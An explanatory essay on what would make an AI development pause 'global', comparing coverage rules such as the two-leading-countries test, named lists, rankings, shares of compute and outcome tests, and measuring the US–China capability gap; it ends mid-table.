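# What makes an AI pause global: covering the two leading AI countries or their top labs, and counting separate rules in force at the same time

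## What an AI pause is and why its coverage must be defined

An AI pause is a temporary halt to a specified kind of AI development, in most proposals the training of systems more capable than any that exist. People who call for a pause usually want it to be global, but they mean different things by "global". Under the two-power definition, a pause on advanced AI development is global if it covers at least the two leading AI countries or their top labs. The two governments need no treaty, because rules adopted separately can together meet the definition if they are in force (legally binding, not merely announced or scheduled) during the same period. If the United States and China each passed a law against training the largest models, and both laws applied from March to August, those six months would count as a global pause.

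Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, and the training and research that would produce more capable ones. A lab is a company or institute that trains frontier AI.

The question became practical in 2026. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* noted that by July, technology executives, security officials and religious leaders were asking whether humanity could pause AI. In September, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for eleven days, and members of Congress introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development across the United States. Washington and Beijing also agreed that month to hold talks on AI, though War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) pointed out that the talks would restrain neither country.

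### Training and compute thresholds

A frontier model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training and determine how the system turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the lab has the model predict each next piece of enormous amounts of text and other data, and adjusts the parameters slightly after every batch to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the lab's software adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. The lab then tests and releases the model, though its own staff may use it well before any customer does.

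Training an AI model takes arithmetic, and regulation usually measures training by the total number of operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a limit on that total, such as 10^25 or 10^26. If one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, ten thousand such chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a project that large. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, lists chip tracking, energy monitoring and data center inspections among the ways to catch a forbidden training run.

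American legislators have not settled on one computing threshold for advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, House bill H.R. 10538 generally treats a system as advanced if training it took at least 10^25 operations, and would have a cabinet secretary revise the figure each year. The threshold in S. 2938, a Senate bill summarized by Congress Docket, is ten times higher. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be "advanced" under the House bill but not under the Senate bill. PauseAI's test covers a model that meets any one of three criteria: more than 10^25 operations, more than 10^12 parameters, or capabilities that developers expect to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The third criterion would cover a model that is unusually capable for the little compute it used, but it requires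 somebody to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

Compute thresholds also have a known weakness because labs keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. A reader commenting on *Is pausing AI possible*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that even a strictly enforced threshold would only slow AI development by a factor of two or four, and thought it misleading to call any such measure a pause. The worry that progress would continue seems right, but the objection to the word "pause" is weaker, since a rule that halts every training run above 10^25 operations does pause those runs, whatever happens below the threshold.

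### Slowdowns, bans and delayed releases

A slowdown reduces the pace of work that continues, and it is easy to confuse with a pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on OpenAI's response to a security failure in August. TIME described the company as slowing down in the headline and as pausing in the summary beneath it. Both descriptions were defensible because OpenAI had stopped some of its training, which slowed its overall progress.

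Dario Amodei, the head of the lab Anthropic, called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for a slower pace in an essay of 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes the essay at length. Yet his outline includes the idea of a 60- to 90-day waiting period before a lab could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, and he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Each of these is a short halt to a specified kind of work, but a waiting period that recurs with every new model limits the pace of development.

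Unlike a pause, a ban has no planned end. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced his legislation, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development. The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also separates the two measures. The ban applies to systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause lasts until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules. A pause whose ending condition is never met is hard to tell from a ban. The forecaster Matthew Barnett made this point in a 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts, citing supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on aboveground nuclear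 tests.

Delaying a model's release keeps it from customers but doesn't necessarily stop any training. The lab may keep using the model in-house, perhaps to build the next one. Companies have sometimes promised to either pause training or delay release, without committing to one. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards. Because of the "and/or", Anthropic could have kept that commitment without halting any training runs. Similarly, a delayed product release is enough for a yes on *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold.

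### Four blanks

The statement "AI is paused" leaves out who has stopped, what they have stopped doing, for how long, and under what kind of rule. The table gives these details for the 2023 open letter, the House bill, OpenAI's halt of September 2026, and, in the last row, the two-power definition. The letter's details come from the summary in Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions*, and the length and scope of OpenAI's halt come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

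| | Who stops | What they stop | For how long | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | All AI labs | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Voluntary, with a government moratorium as fallback |
| H.R. 10538 | Developers subject to US law | Training, modifying or fine-tuning systems at or above 10^25 operations; deploying unreleased ones | Until a new department is fully staffed and has safety rules | Statute (still a bill in committee) |
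| OpenAI, September 2026 | One lab | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | The company's own decision |
| Two-power definition | At least the two leading countries or their top labs | Open, beyond "advanced AI development" | Open | Mostly open; separate rules must be in force together |

The definition specifies which countries or labs must be pausing for a pause to count as global. This part of any definition is its coverage condition. The definition only partly specifies what kinds of commitment count. Separate rules count if they are in force at the same time, but it is unclear whether a promise by the top labs that no court could enforce would also count.

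The term "AI pause" doesn't specify how long development would stop, and proposals differ widely. Astral Codex Ten sorts the positions in the 2023 debate partly by duration. Some people wanted a fixed six months, some a "surgical" pause just before dangerous AI arrives that lasts as long as the leader can stop without losing its lead, some a pause until regulators are ready, and some a total stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could be a very long time.

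Leaving these blanks empty means that some odd cases count as global pauses. One is an eleven-day halt by both leading countries on all runs above 10^25 operations. Another is a two-year halt on runs above 10^30, even if no lab had planned a run that large. The definition allows these cases because calling a pause "global" isn't meant to guarantee that it works. A pause could easily meet the definition without stopping progress or lasting.

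### Why coverage matters

Suppose two rivals, A and B, which could be governments or labs, each choose whether to pause or race. Both would rather pause together than race together, and the worst outcome for either is to pause while the other races. The numbers below are invented, and their order matters much more than their size. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
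| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best by pausing if it is sure that B will pause (4 against 3), and by racing if it is sure that B will race (2 against 0). When A is unsure, its best choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B pausing. Pausing is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so pausing is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Two parties who both want the joint pause can therefore end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will pause. Wagman (2026) likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for Washington and Beijing only when each is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

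The problem is worse if racing alone is the best outcome of all. If the 3s become 5s, A should race whatever it believes about B, because racing earns 5 rather than 4 if B pauses, and 2 rather than 0 if B races. Making A more confident that B will pause no longer helps. Racing alone would have to become less attractive, for example through a penalty of more than one point. Much of the disagreement about pausing is over which of these two games the United States and China are in, and the example can't settle that.

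It does show why a pause that binds only one side differs from one that binds both. A rule that binds only A puts A in the cell worth 0, and the coverage condition does not count that case as global.

There is some evidence that people in the industry see things this way. S. 4214, a U.S. Senate bill, cites Amodei's 2026 remark that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. PauseAI wants individual countries to act now, but concedes that nobody can expect a country or company to hold back for long while its competitors carry on. Opponents of a pause have the same fear. Representative Brett Guthrie rejected a moratorium in October 2026, arguing that "China's not going to stop", as MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported. In the example's terms, Guthrie thinks *p* is close to zero. If he is right, racing is the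 better choice in either version of the game.

The example can mislead in two ways. First, not everyone prefers the joint pause to the joint race. Amodei objects to pausing partly because the world would forgo the benefits of AI, which would happen even if every country stopped. Second, stopping alone isn't always a disaster. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration of the surgical pause, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West can stop for just under two years and still finish first. But the lead may be short. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, expected the American lead at the start of 2027 to be around two months. That is long enough for a six-week delay but almost certainly too short to staff a federal department.

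### Why the test has to be in writing

Forecasters are the first to need exact wording, because they have to settle each question as yes or no using written rules, called resolution criteria. The contract terms for *AIPAUSE* on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on future events, count a pause of any length by any one of four labs, if the lab stops work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) also set no minimum length, but it required one of three labs to pause all training runs above a certain size. OpenAI's eleven-day pause would seem to satisfy Kalshi's wording, and would arguably satisfy Metaculus' if that question had not closed in January 2026. It falls well short of the two-power definition.

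So a probability means little without its criteria. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would reach an agreement before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. The two-power definition doesn't require an agreement, and an agreement to limit development might not be a pause, so the 9% isn't an estimate of the chance of a global pause.

A gap in a question's wording sometimes goes unnoticed until a trader asks about it. On Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, one trader asked whether regulations that stalled progress only in the United States would count. The question's author replied that the plateau had to be global but the policies did not. This standard depends on the policies' effect, so one country's law would count if it somehow stalled AI everywhere, but laws in both leading countries would not count if progress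 continued. The two-power definition depends on who is bound by the rules, which an observer can check on the day they take effect.

Lawmakers also need a written test so that developers can tell which systems a law covers. H.R. 10538, for example, carries fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless breaches of some provisions. A legislator who would restrain labs at home only if foreign labs stopped too must also define "stopped" and specify which foreign labs matter, because otherwise people could declare the condition met or unmet to suit themselves.

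Campaigners need a definition of a global pause to know what they are asking for and when they have got it. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, was surprised by how misleading the terms were and thought many opponents had been arguing against something supporters weren't proposing. PauseAI has a definite standard for its treaty, which every member state of the United Nations must sign. If only the United States and China halted, the pause would be global under the two-power definition, but PauseAI's treaty would still be more than 190 signatures short.

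## Ways of drawing the line around "global"

Definitions of a global AI pause can use five kinds of coverage condition. The first requires everyone to stop. The second names the countries or labs that must stop. The third requires a certain number of those at the top of a ranking to stop. The fourth requires the participants to account for a set share of some activity, such as the world's AI training. The fifth requires that AI has stopped improving, regardless of who has stopped. The two-power definition is of the third kind, because it requires the top two countries or their labs to stop, whichever they are.

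### Everyone, or everyone who matters

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, appealed to "all AI labs" and said the pause should "include all key actors". It defined neither term, and a university group with a few dozen chips is an AI lab but hardly a key actor.

For a six-month pause this probably didn't matter, because the GPT-4 threshold was high enough that most labs had nothing to stop. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the call addressed "a very small pool of actors", and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. During a pause of several years, though, labs that started far from the frontier could reach it, and somebody would have to keep deciding which labs had become key actors. Anthropic's appeal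 of June 2026 has the same difficulty. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes it as a call for the world's "major" labs to slow down or temporarily pause.

The signatories also didn't specify which governments, or how many, should impose the fallback moratorium.

*We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing, describes a much broader "global regulation-backed pause on all investment in and work on" making AI more capable in general than it already is. Its author says this would happen if everyone else saw the risks the same way, but is less sure whether a partial pause would be good.

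If a pause must cover everyone to count as global, one small country could disqualify it by refusing to join, even if that country had no lab near the frontier. Enforcing such a pause might also be dangerous. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the 2023 debate, argues that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Someone who accepts this has a reason to prefer narrower coverage, or to oppose pausing altogether, as the essay does.

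### Named lists

Naming the countries removes the guesswork about who counts. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* concerns a halt before 2034 to work approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The restriction has to be binding and come with real enforcement, though a "coordinated set of national policies" can qualify as well as a treaty. The question's author then gives two ways to satisfy the coverage condition:

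- Under Option A, all major technological powers adopt the moratorium, including at minimum the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom.
- Under Option B, a smaller coalition adopts it and commits to enforcing it against outsiders, through diplomatic pressure such as sanctions and through credible threats of something stronger, possibly cyberattacks or military force.

Option A is stricter than the two-power definition as long as the United States and China are the two leaders, because it requires both of them and two more. Option B is neither stricter nor looser. The United States and the EU could satisfy it by pausing and threatening China, even if Chinese labs kept training, but a pause by the United States and China that left everyone else alone would fail it. Traders in this small market put the chance of a yes at 23%, but a yes could mean either of two very different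 outcomes.

In arms control, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a much longer list of countries, and it takes effect only when all 44 have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations of 1994 to 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The negotiators presumably treated a reactor as a rough sign that a country might one day be able to build a bomb, and wanted to cover countries with that capability even if they had not used it.

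The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *History of the Treaty*, 35 of the 44 states have ratified it and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Each of the 44 effectively has a veto. India refused to support the draft partly because of this rule, which it considered unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. A conference paper on the site of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) notes "no tangible progress" since 2023 toward ratification by the nuclear-armed holdouts. The paper urges states to maintain their moratoria on testing in the meantime, but acknowledges that these lack the treaty's permanent and binding effect.

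An AI pause that needed 44 ratifications to count as global might well never qualify, even if all the countries that mattered had paused.

A list can also be as short as two countries. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) names the US and China, which most people would regard as the leaders, and forecasters gave a 19% chance of such a treaty by 2030 and 40% by 2040. But the treaty only has to control or monitor AI development, so one that made labs report their largest training runs would count. Separate national pauses in both countries would not count, because the question requires a treaty.

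### Lists on which one name is enough

The Metaculus and Kalshi questions about AI pauses each name a few labs and count a pause by any one of them. Metaculus's criteria, as copied in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, require "at least one of" the labs to announce a pause and cite safety reasons. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of such a pause before 2026 at 2.5%. According to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026), Kalshi traders put the chance of a qualifying pause before 2027 at 10% in early June 2026, though only about $5,000 had been traded.

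Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked OpenAI's August pause to the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The pause arguably met Kalshi's rule, though a security failure may not count as a safety reason. By 10 October, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month at 40% (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). Like the others, that figure concerns a single lab.

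Another Manifold question counts any technology company worth more than $100 billion or with annual revenue above $50 billion, rather than listing companies by name. A cut in AI research spending qualifies if the company gives safety as the main reason, so a large firm that has never trained a frontier model could settle the question by making such a cut.

Two other Manifold questions, listed as related on Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, use different adjectives for the pause. One asks about a "global 'pause' on cutting-edge AI research due to government regulation" by 2025, which traders put at 1%. The other asks whether an "international pause on large AI training runs" will be in effect on 1 January 2028, which they put at 5%. A US–China pause would seem to qualify as "international", which implies at least two countries, whereas "global" implies no particular minimum. Under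 its title, the second question also depends on a single day, so a pause from January to December 2027 wouldn't count, even though it would satisfy the two-power definition for the whole year.

### Ranks

A list goes out of date, but a ranking can be updated. One Manifold question asks whether the AI safety community will have achieved a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027, and requires at least two of three things:

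- at least three of the top five AI-producing countries sign a formal agreement to limit or pause certain kinds of AI development;
- at least three of the top five labs publicly commit to significant voluntary slowdowns and carry them out;
- at least three of the top five countries put up substantial regulatory barriers to rapid AI development.

The ranking of countries comes from a tool published by Stanford University, or from a newer report with a similar method. In August 2025, the author corrected the third condition to limit it to the top five.

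The three-of-five count can be reached without the United States or China. If the countries ranked third, fourth and fifth signed an agreement and passed strict laws at home, they would meet the first and third conditions. The question also requires a material change in the pace of development, which might rule this case out. The two-power definition doesn't have this problem, because it requires both of the top two countries to take part.

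Another approach is to measure how close a lab is to the leader. *Long list of AI questions* defines a leading lab as one that has, within the past two years, done a training run with at least a hundredth of the compute of the largest run up to that point. At a 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, the organizers counted an actor as at the forefront if it had done a run with at least a tenth of the compute of the one that produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If the run used for comparison took 5 × 10^26 operations, a lab would need a run of at least 5 × 10^24 under the first rule and 5 × 10^25 under the second.

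Under a distance rule, the number of leaders depends on how many actors are close to the front. The workshop's participants put the chance of more than ten forefront actors in 2030 at either 51% or 68%, depending on what governments did about hardware. A pause that had to cover every such actor could therefore need to include more than ten. Under the two-power definition, the number of countries is always two, however many others are close behind.

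### Shares of activity

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how a share can work. According to *Paris Agreement*, a page by the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC), the treaty was to take effect thirty days after at least 55 parties had joined that together accounted for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. By 21 September 2016, 60 countries had joined, enough to meet the first condition, but they accounted for only a little over 47.5% of emissions (United Nations, 2016). The share passed 55% on 5 October, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than a year after governments had adopted it.

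The United States and China could not have brought the agreement into force by themselves. Wikipedia's *Paris Agreement* gives their combined share of emissions as almost 40%, and they were only two of the 55 parties required. The agreement could have entered into force without them, but only if countries responsible for about nine-tenths of the remaining emissions had joined. Unlike the test-ban treaty's list, a share rule lets other countries make up for a missing one.

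For AI, the natural quantity to measure would be computing power used for training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States does 70% of the world's frontier training, China 20% and everyone else 10%. Under a 55% rule, a pause by the United States alone would count as global. An 85% rule would require both the United States and China but no one else, which matches the two-power definition. A 95% rule would require some other countries to pause too.

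A small shift in shares would break the match at 85%. If China's share fell to 10% and the rest of the world's rose to 20%, the two powers would fail with 80%, and a coalition of everyone except China would pass with 90%. The shares are also hard to measure. The Paris negotiators worked from a 2015 list of emissions, but governments have no agreed list of training compute, and labs often keep the size of their training runs secret.

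### Outcomes

Only Manifold's question about a deliberate "AI winter" depends on results. It requires both significant actions intended to pause AI and an apparent stall in capabilities of at least 12 months.

One trader asked what would happen if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all paused while Meta and a Chinese company carried on. He inferred from the author's earlier answers that the question would resolve no if the best models kept improving and yes if they didn't. Another trader asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that wrecked the island's chip industry. The author thought this might count if China had acted partly to slow AI down, but warned that he would have to judge whether the slowdown was deliberate enough.

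The big advantage of an outcome test is that nobody can pass it by halting training runs that no lab was planning anyway. But nobody can tell whether a pause is global until at least a year after it starts. The question's author said that if a plateau were under way when the question ended in 2030, he would wait to see whether it lasted 12 months. He also conceded that his decision would be subjective. It would be hard to tell whether the pause had slowed progress or labs had run short of chips or ideas. An outcome test also makes whether a pause counts as global depend on whether it works.

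### One event under every definition

Suppose the United States and China each pass a law that bans training runs above 10^26 operations for a year. Neither threatens other countries, and the EU and the UK pass nothing. The table shows whether this would count as a global pause under each definition, ignoring the deadlines in the forecasting questions. The two treaty rows apply the treaties' own numbers to AI.

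| Definition | Kind | Does the event count? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, open letter | Everyone | No | Labs could still beat GPT-4 with runs below 10^26, and labs elsewhere could train anything |
| *We're Not Ready* | Everyone | No | Most countries and most AI research carry on |
| Manifold, moratorium before 2034, Option A | List | No | The EU and the UK are missing |
| Manifold, moratorium before 2034, Option B | List | No | No commitment to enforce against outsiders |
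| Test-ban treaty rule | List | No | 2 of 44 |
| Metaculus, US–China treaty | List | No | Two laws are not a treaty |
| Metaculus, any of three labs | List, one is enough | Probably | A lab would have to announce its halt and cite safety |
| Kalshi, any of four labs | List, one is enough | Probably | Labs would stop, but perhaps only because the law made them |
| Manifold, any large technology company | Size, one is enough | Probably not | The question's background notes distinguish obeying a regulation from pausing for safety |
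| Manifold, "international pause" in effect on 1 January 2028 | Title only | Probably | Two countries are international, if the year includes that day |
| Manifold, two of three conditions | Rank | No | Only two of the top five countries have acted |
| Two-power definition | Rank | Yes | Both leading countries are covered at once |
| Paris Agreement rule | Share | No | 2 parties of the 55 needed, whatever their share |
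| Manifold, 12-month stall | Outcome | Unknown for a year | Depends on whether AI keeps improving |

The pause clearly counts as global only under the two-power definition. The oddest result comes from the definition based on large technology companies, under which a law that halted the biggest training runs in both leading countries might not count as a pause by even one company.

If the EU and the UK passed the same law, the answer under Option A would change to yes, provided that all four enforced it. The answer to the question with three conditions would still be no, because a yes requires meeting two of them. Even if the UK ranked in the top five, three countries with strict laws would meet only one condition.

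### The case for and against a minimum of two

The best reason for requiring more than one country is the danger of stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an appeal whose signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". A pause must cover at least two countries to stop both the leader and its closest rival.

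A minimum of two is also easy to apply, because once the two leaders are known, nobody has to estimate each country's share of the world's training or decide whether capabilities have stalled.

A pause that covers only two countries may still reach most of the work it is meant to stop. If a country's labs cannot train above 10^26 operations, a ban on such training changes nothing there. A hundred such countries could sign, showing broad diplomatic support, without halting any training runs. The Future of Life Institute's remark about a small pool of actors supports this conclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise starts from a coalition led by the United States and China.

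One objection is that, under this definition, a pause could count as global while covering only two countries and leaving out roughly four in five people. Others have called a pause with this coverage "bilateral", including the blog Marginal Revolution, in a post about a possible agreement between the United States and China that is listed on Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026).

Calling a pause "global" also matters politically. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reported that China was setting up an international AI body in Shanghai, open to states well outside the existing Western-led summits, and presenting it as an answer to "the call of the Global South" for more say over AI rules. Governments that want more say would reasonably resent being told that two others had arranged a global pause without them. India's quarrel with the test-ban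 treaty suggests that a government may object to the rule for counting participants as well as to the policy.

This objection seems right about the word "global" but weaker against the definition. The word could describe who has agreed to a pause or how much of frontier AI development has stopped. Most readers will take it in the first sense, while the two-power definition is a rough test of the second. Anyone using the definition in public would do better to say "a pause by the United States and China" and let people decide how global that is.

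A harder problem is that two is the right minimum only when exactly two countries are at or near the frontier. In a scenario from the 2023 Metaculus workshop, only four actors could build the next generation of models: OpenAI with Microsoft, Google with DeepMind, Anthropic, and the US government. China had not yet trained a language model as good as GPT-4. An American halt alone would have stopped every actor at the frontier, but under the two-power definition it would not have been global until China joined, even though China had almost nothing to stop. If three countries were level instead, a pause by two of them would count as global even while the third raced ahead.

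## Identifying the two leading countries and their top labs

The two-power definition doesn't name the United States or China, so anyone who applies it has to rank countries first. They could rank them by the capability of each country's best model, computing power, the number of notable models, or an index that combines many such measures. The choice of measure makes little difference to the top two, but it changes which country comes third.

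### Measures of leadership

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and the best score of any model has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows the index alongside chip shares, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Stanford University's model counts, as summarized by AI Info Trend in *2026 AI Index*.

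| Measure | United States | China | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, Epoch index, 1 September 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 157.3 (Kimi K3) | 142.5 (Mistral Medium 3.5, France) |
| Share of the world's AI computing power received since 2022, as of November 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Unclear; all other countries share about 18% |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 5 (South Korea) |

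Each country's best model is the most relevant measure, because the definition is about frontier AI. In the September data, China was about 5 points behind the United States, and France was about 15 points behind China. The American score has since risen. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174.

A single test can produce a very different ranking. When the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding (roughly, building web pages). The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported scores of 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, but put K3's accuracy on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, at only about 39%. British and American government testers found K3 significantly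 below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An index built from many tests is less likely to rank a model first because of one outstanding skill, but Epoch's index covers only the models Epoch has scored, and a lab can train a model to do well on benchmarks.

Computing power measures a country's capacity to train models rather than the models it has trained. The shares in the table imply that the United States has about seven times as much as China, whereas 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16. The two figures may count different things, such as chips located in a country and chips its companies control. National totals probably understate what Chinese labs can use. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,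 reported that Chinese firms rent computing power abroad, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

These shares don't strictly prove that China is second, because another country could have more than 10%. But that country would need over half of everything outside the United States and China. Counting data centers is an even cruder measure, because a small server hall adds as much to the total as an enormous campus. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

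The number of notable models measures output. China's total was 15 in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), so it doubled to 30 in 2025. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* instead lists 31 Chinese models for 2025, and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom. South Korea is third on this measure, but Epoch's September data include no South Korean models.

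Composite indices, such as the Stanford tool that one of the Manifold questions uses to rank countries, depend on how they weight their components. The United States has far more private AI investment ($285.9 billion against China's $12.4 billion), while China leads in patents, publications and industrial robots. An index that favored patents and robots might put China first, but this wouldn't affect the two-power definition, which needs the right pair in either order. Measures per person are a bigger problem because small countries do well on them. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, though neither is likely to produce the next frontier model.

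Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people often mistake a country's resources for frontier capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but is short of the advanced chips needed to use it for AI training. This seems a good reason not to use a composite index here. A composite index covers a country's whole AI sector, and a pause on frontier development would not affect most of that sector.

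### How far behind China is

To find China's lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had beaten that score by more than a point when it came out on 5 March, so by this method China was a little over four months behind on the day of K3's release.

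The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, so a figure calculated on the day of a big Chinese release will make the race look closer than it usually is. K3 was still the best Chinese model in the data on 1 September, when the lag was nearly six months. Epoch's average lag from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was seven months, with a range of four to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

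Other estimates are similar. American government evaluators tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and guessed six. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind, and Ahmed wrote in November that the gap might reach nine months. The Metaculus forecast of a roughly two-month lead at the start of 2027 now looks too low.

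Epoch AI also measures the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. On cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put that gap at six to seven months. These figures are easy to misread as the gap between the countries. The two comparisons overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but they aren't the same.

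The gap between US and Chinese models is more useful to measure in months than as a percentage, because a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a 3% gap in October, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark, but the Chinese model ranked sixth and only three of the top 15 were Chinese. K3 was also about 3% behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index, where that gap amounted to more than four months of progress. Stanford HAI's 2.7% gap in March has the same limitation. The lag in months also depends on how it is calculated, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three methods that give different answers.

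None of these figures measures how well China would do by itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs could not follow American ones. Following includes training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copying techniques that American labs have already shown to work.

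### Third place

The best developer outside the two countries in Epoch's September data is Mistral, a French company. By Epoch's method, Mistral Medium 3.5 was about 13 months behind the United States and about nine months behind China when it came out in April 2026. Without the one-point allowance, the lag behind the United States would be 16 months, because OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored a fraction of a point higher than Mistral's model.

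France, where Mistral is based, is therefore clearly third among the home countries of AI companies, which supports a minimum of two countries for now. But Mistral's lag of 13 months is shorter than some of the pauses that campaigners want. What Mistral or another outsider could do during such a pause is a separate problem.

### Two readings of "or their top labs"

"Or their top labs" could mean the top labs in each leading country or the top labs in the world. The first reading is more natural grammatically because "their" most naturally refers to the countries. But a reader who sees that "the top labs have paused" could easily take it to mean the world's top labs, which may all be American.

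The top four AI labs worldwide were all American in late November 2026. In Ahmed's figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. If "the top labs" means these four, it includes no Chinese lab, so the same pause can count as global under one reading and not the other.

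| Labs that pause | Per-country reading | Worldwide reading, top four |
|---|---|---|
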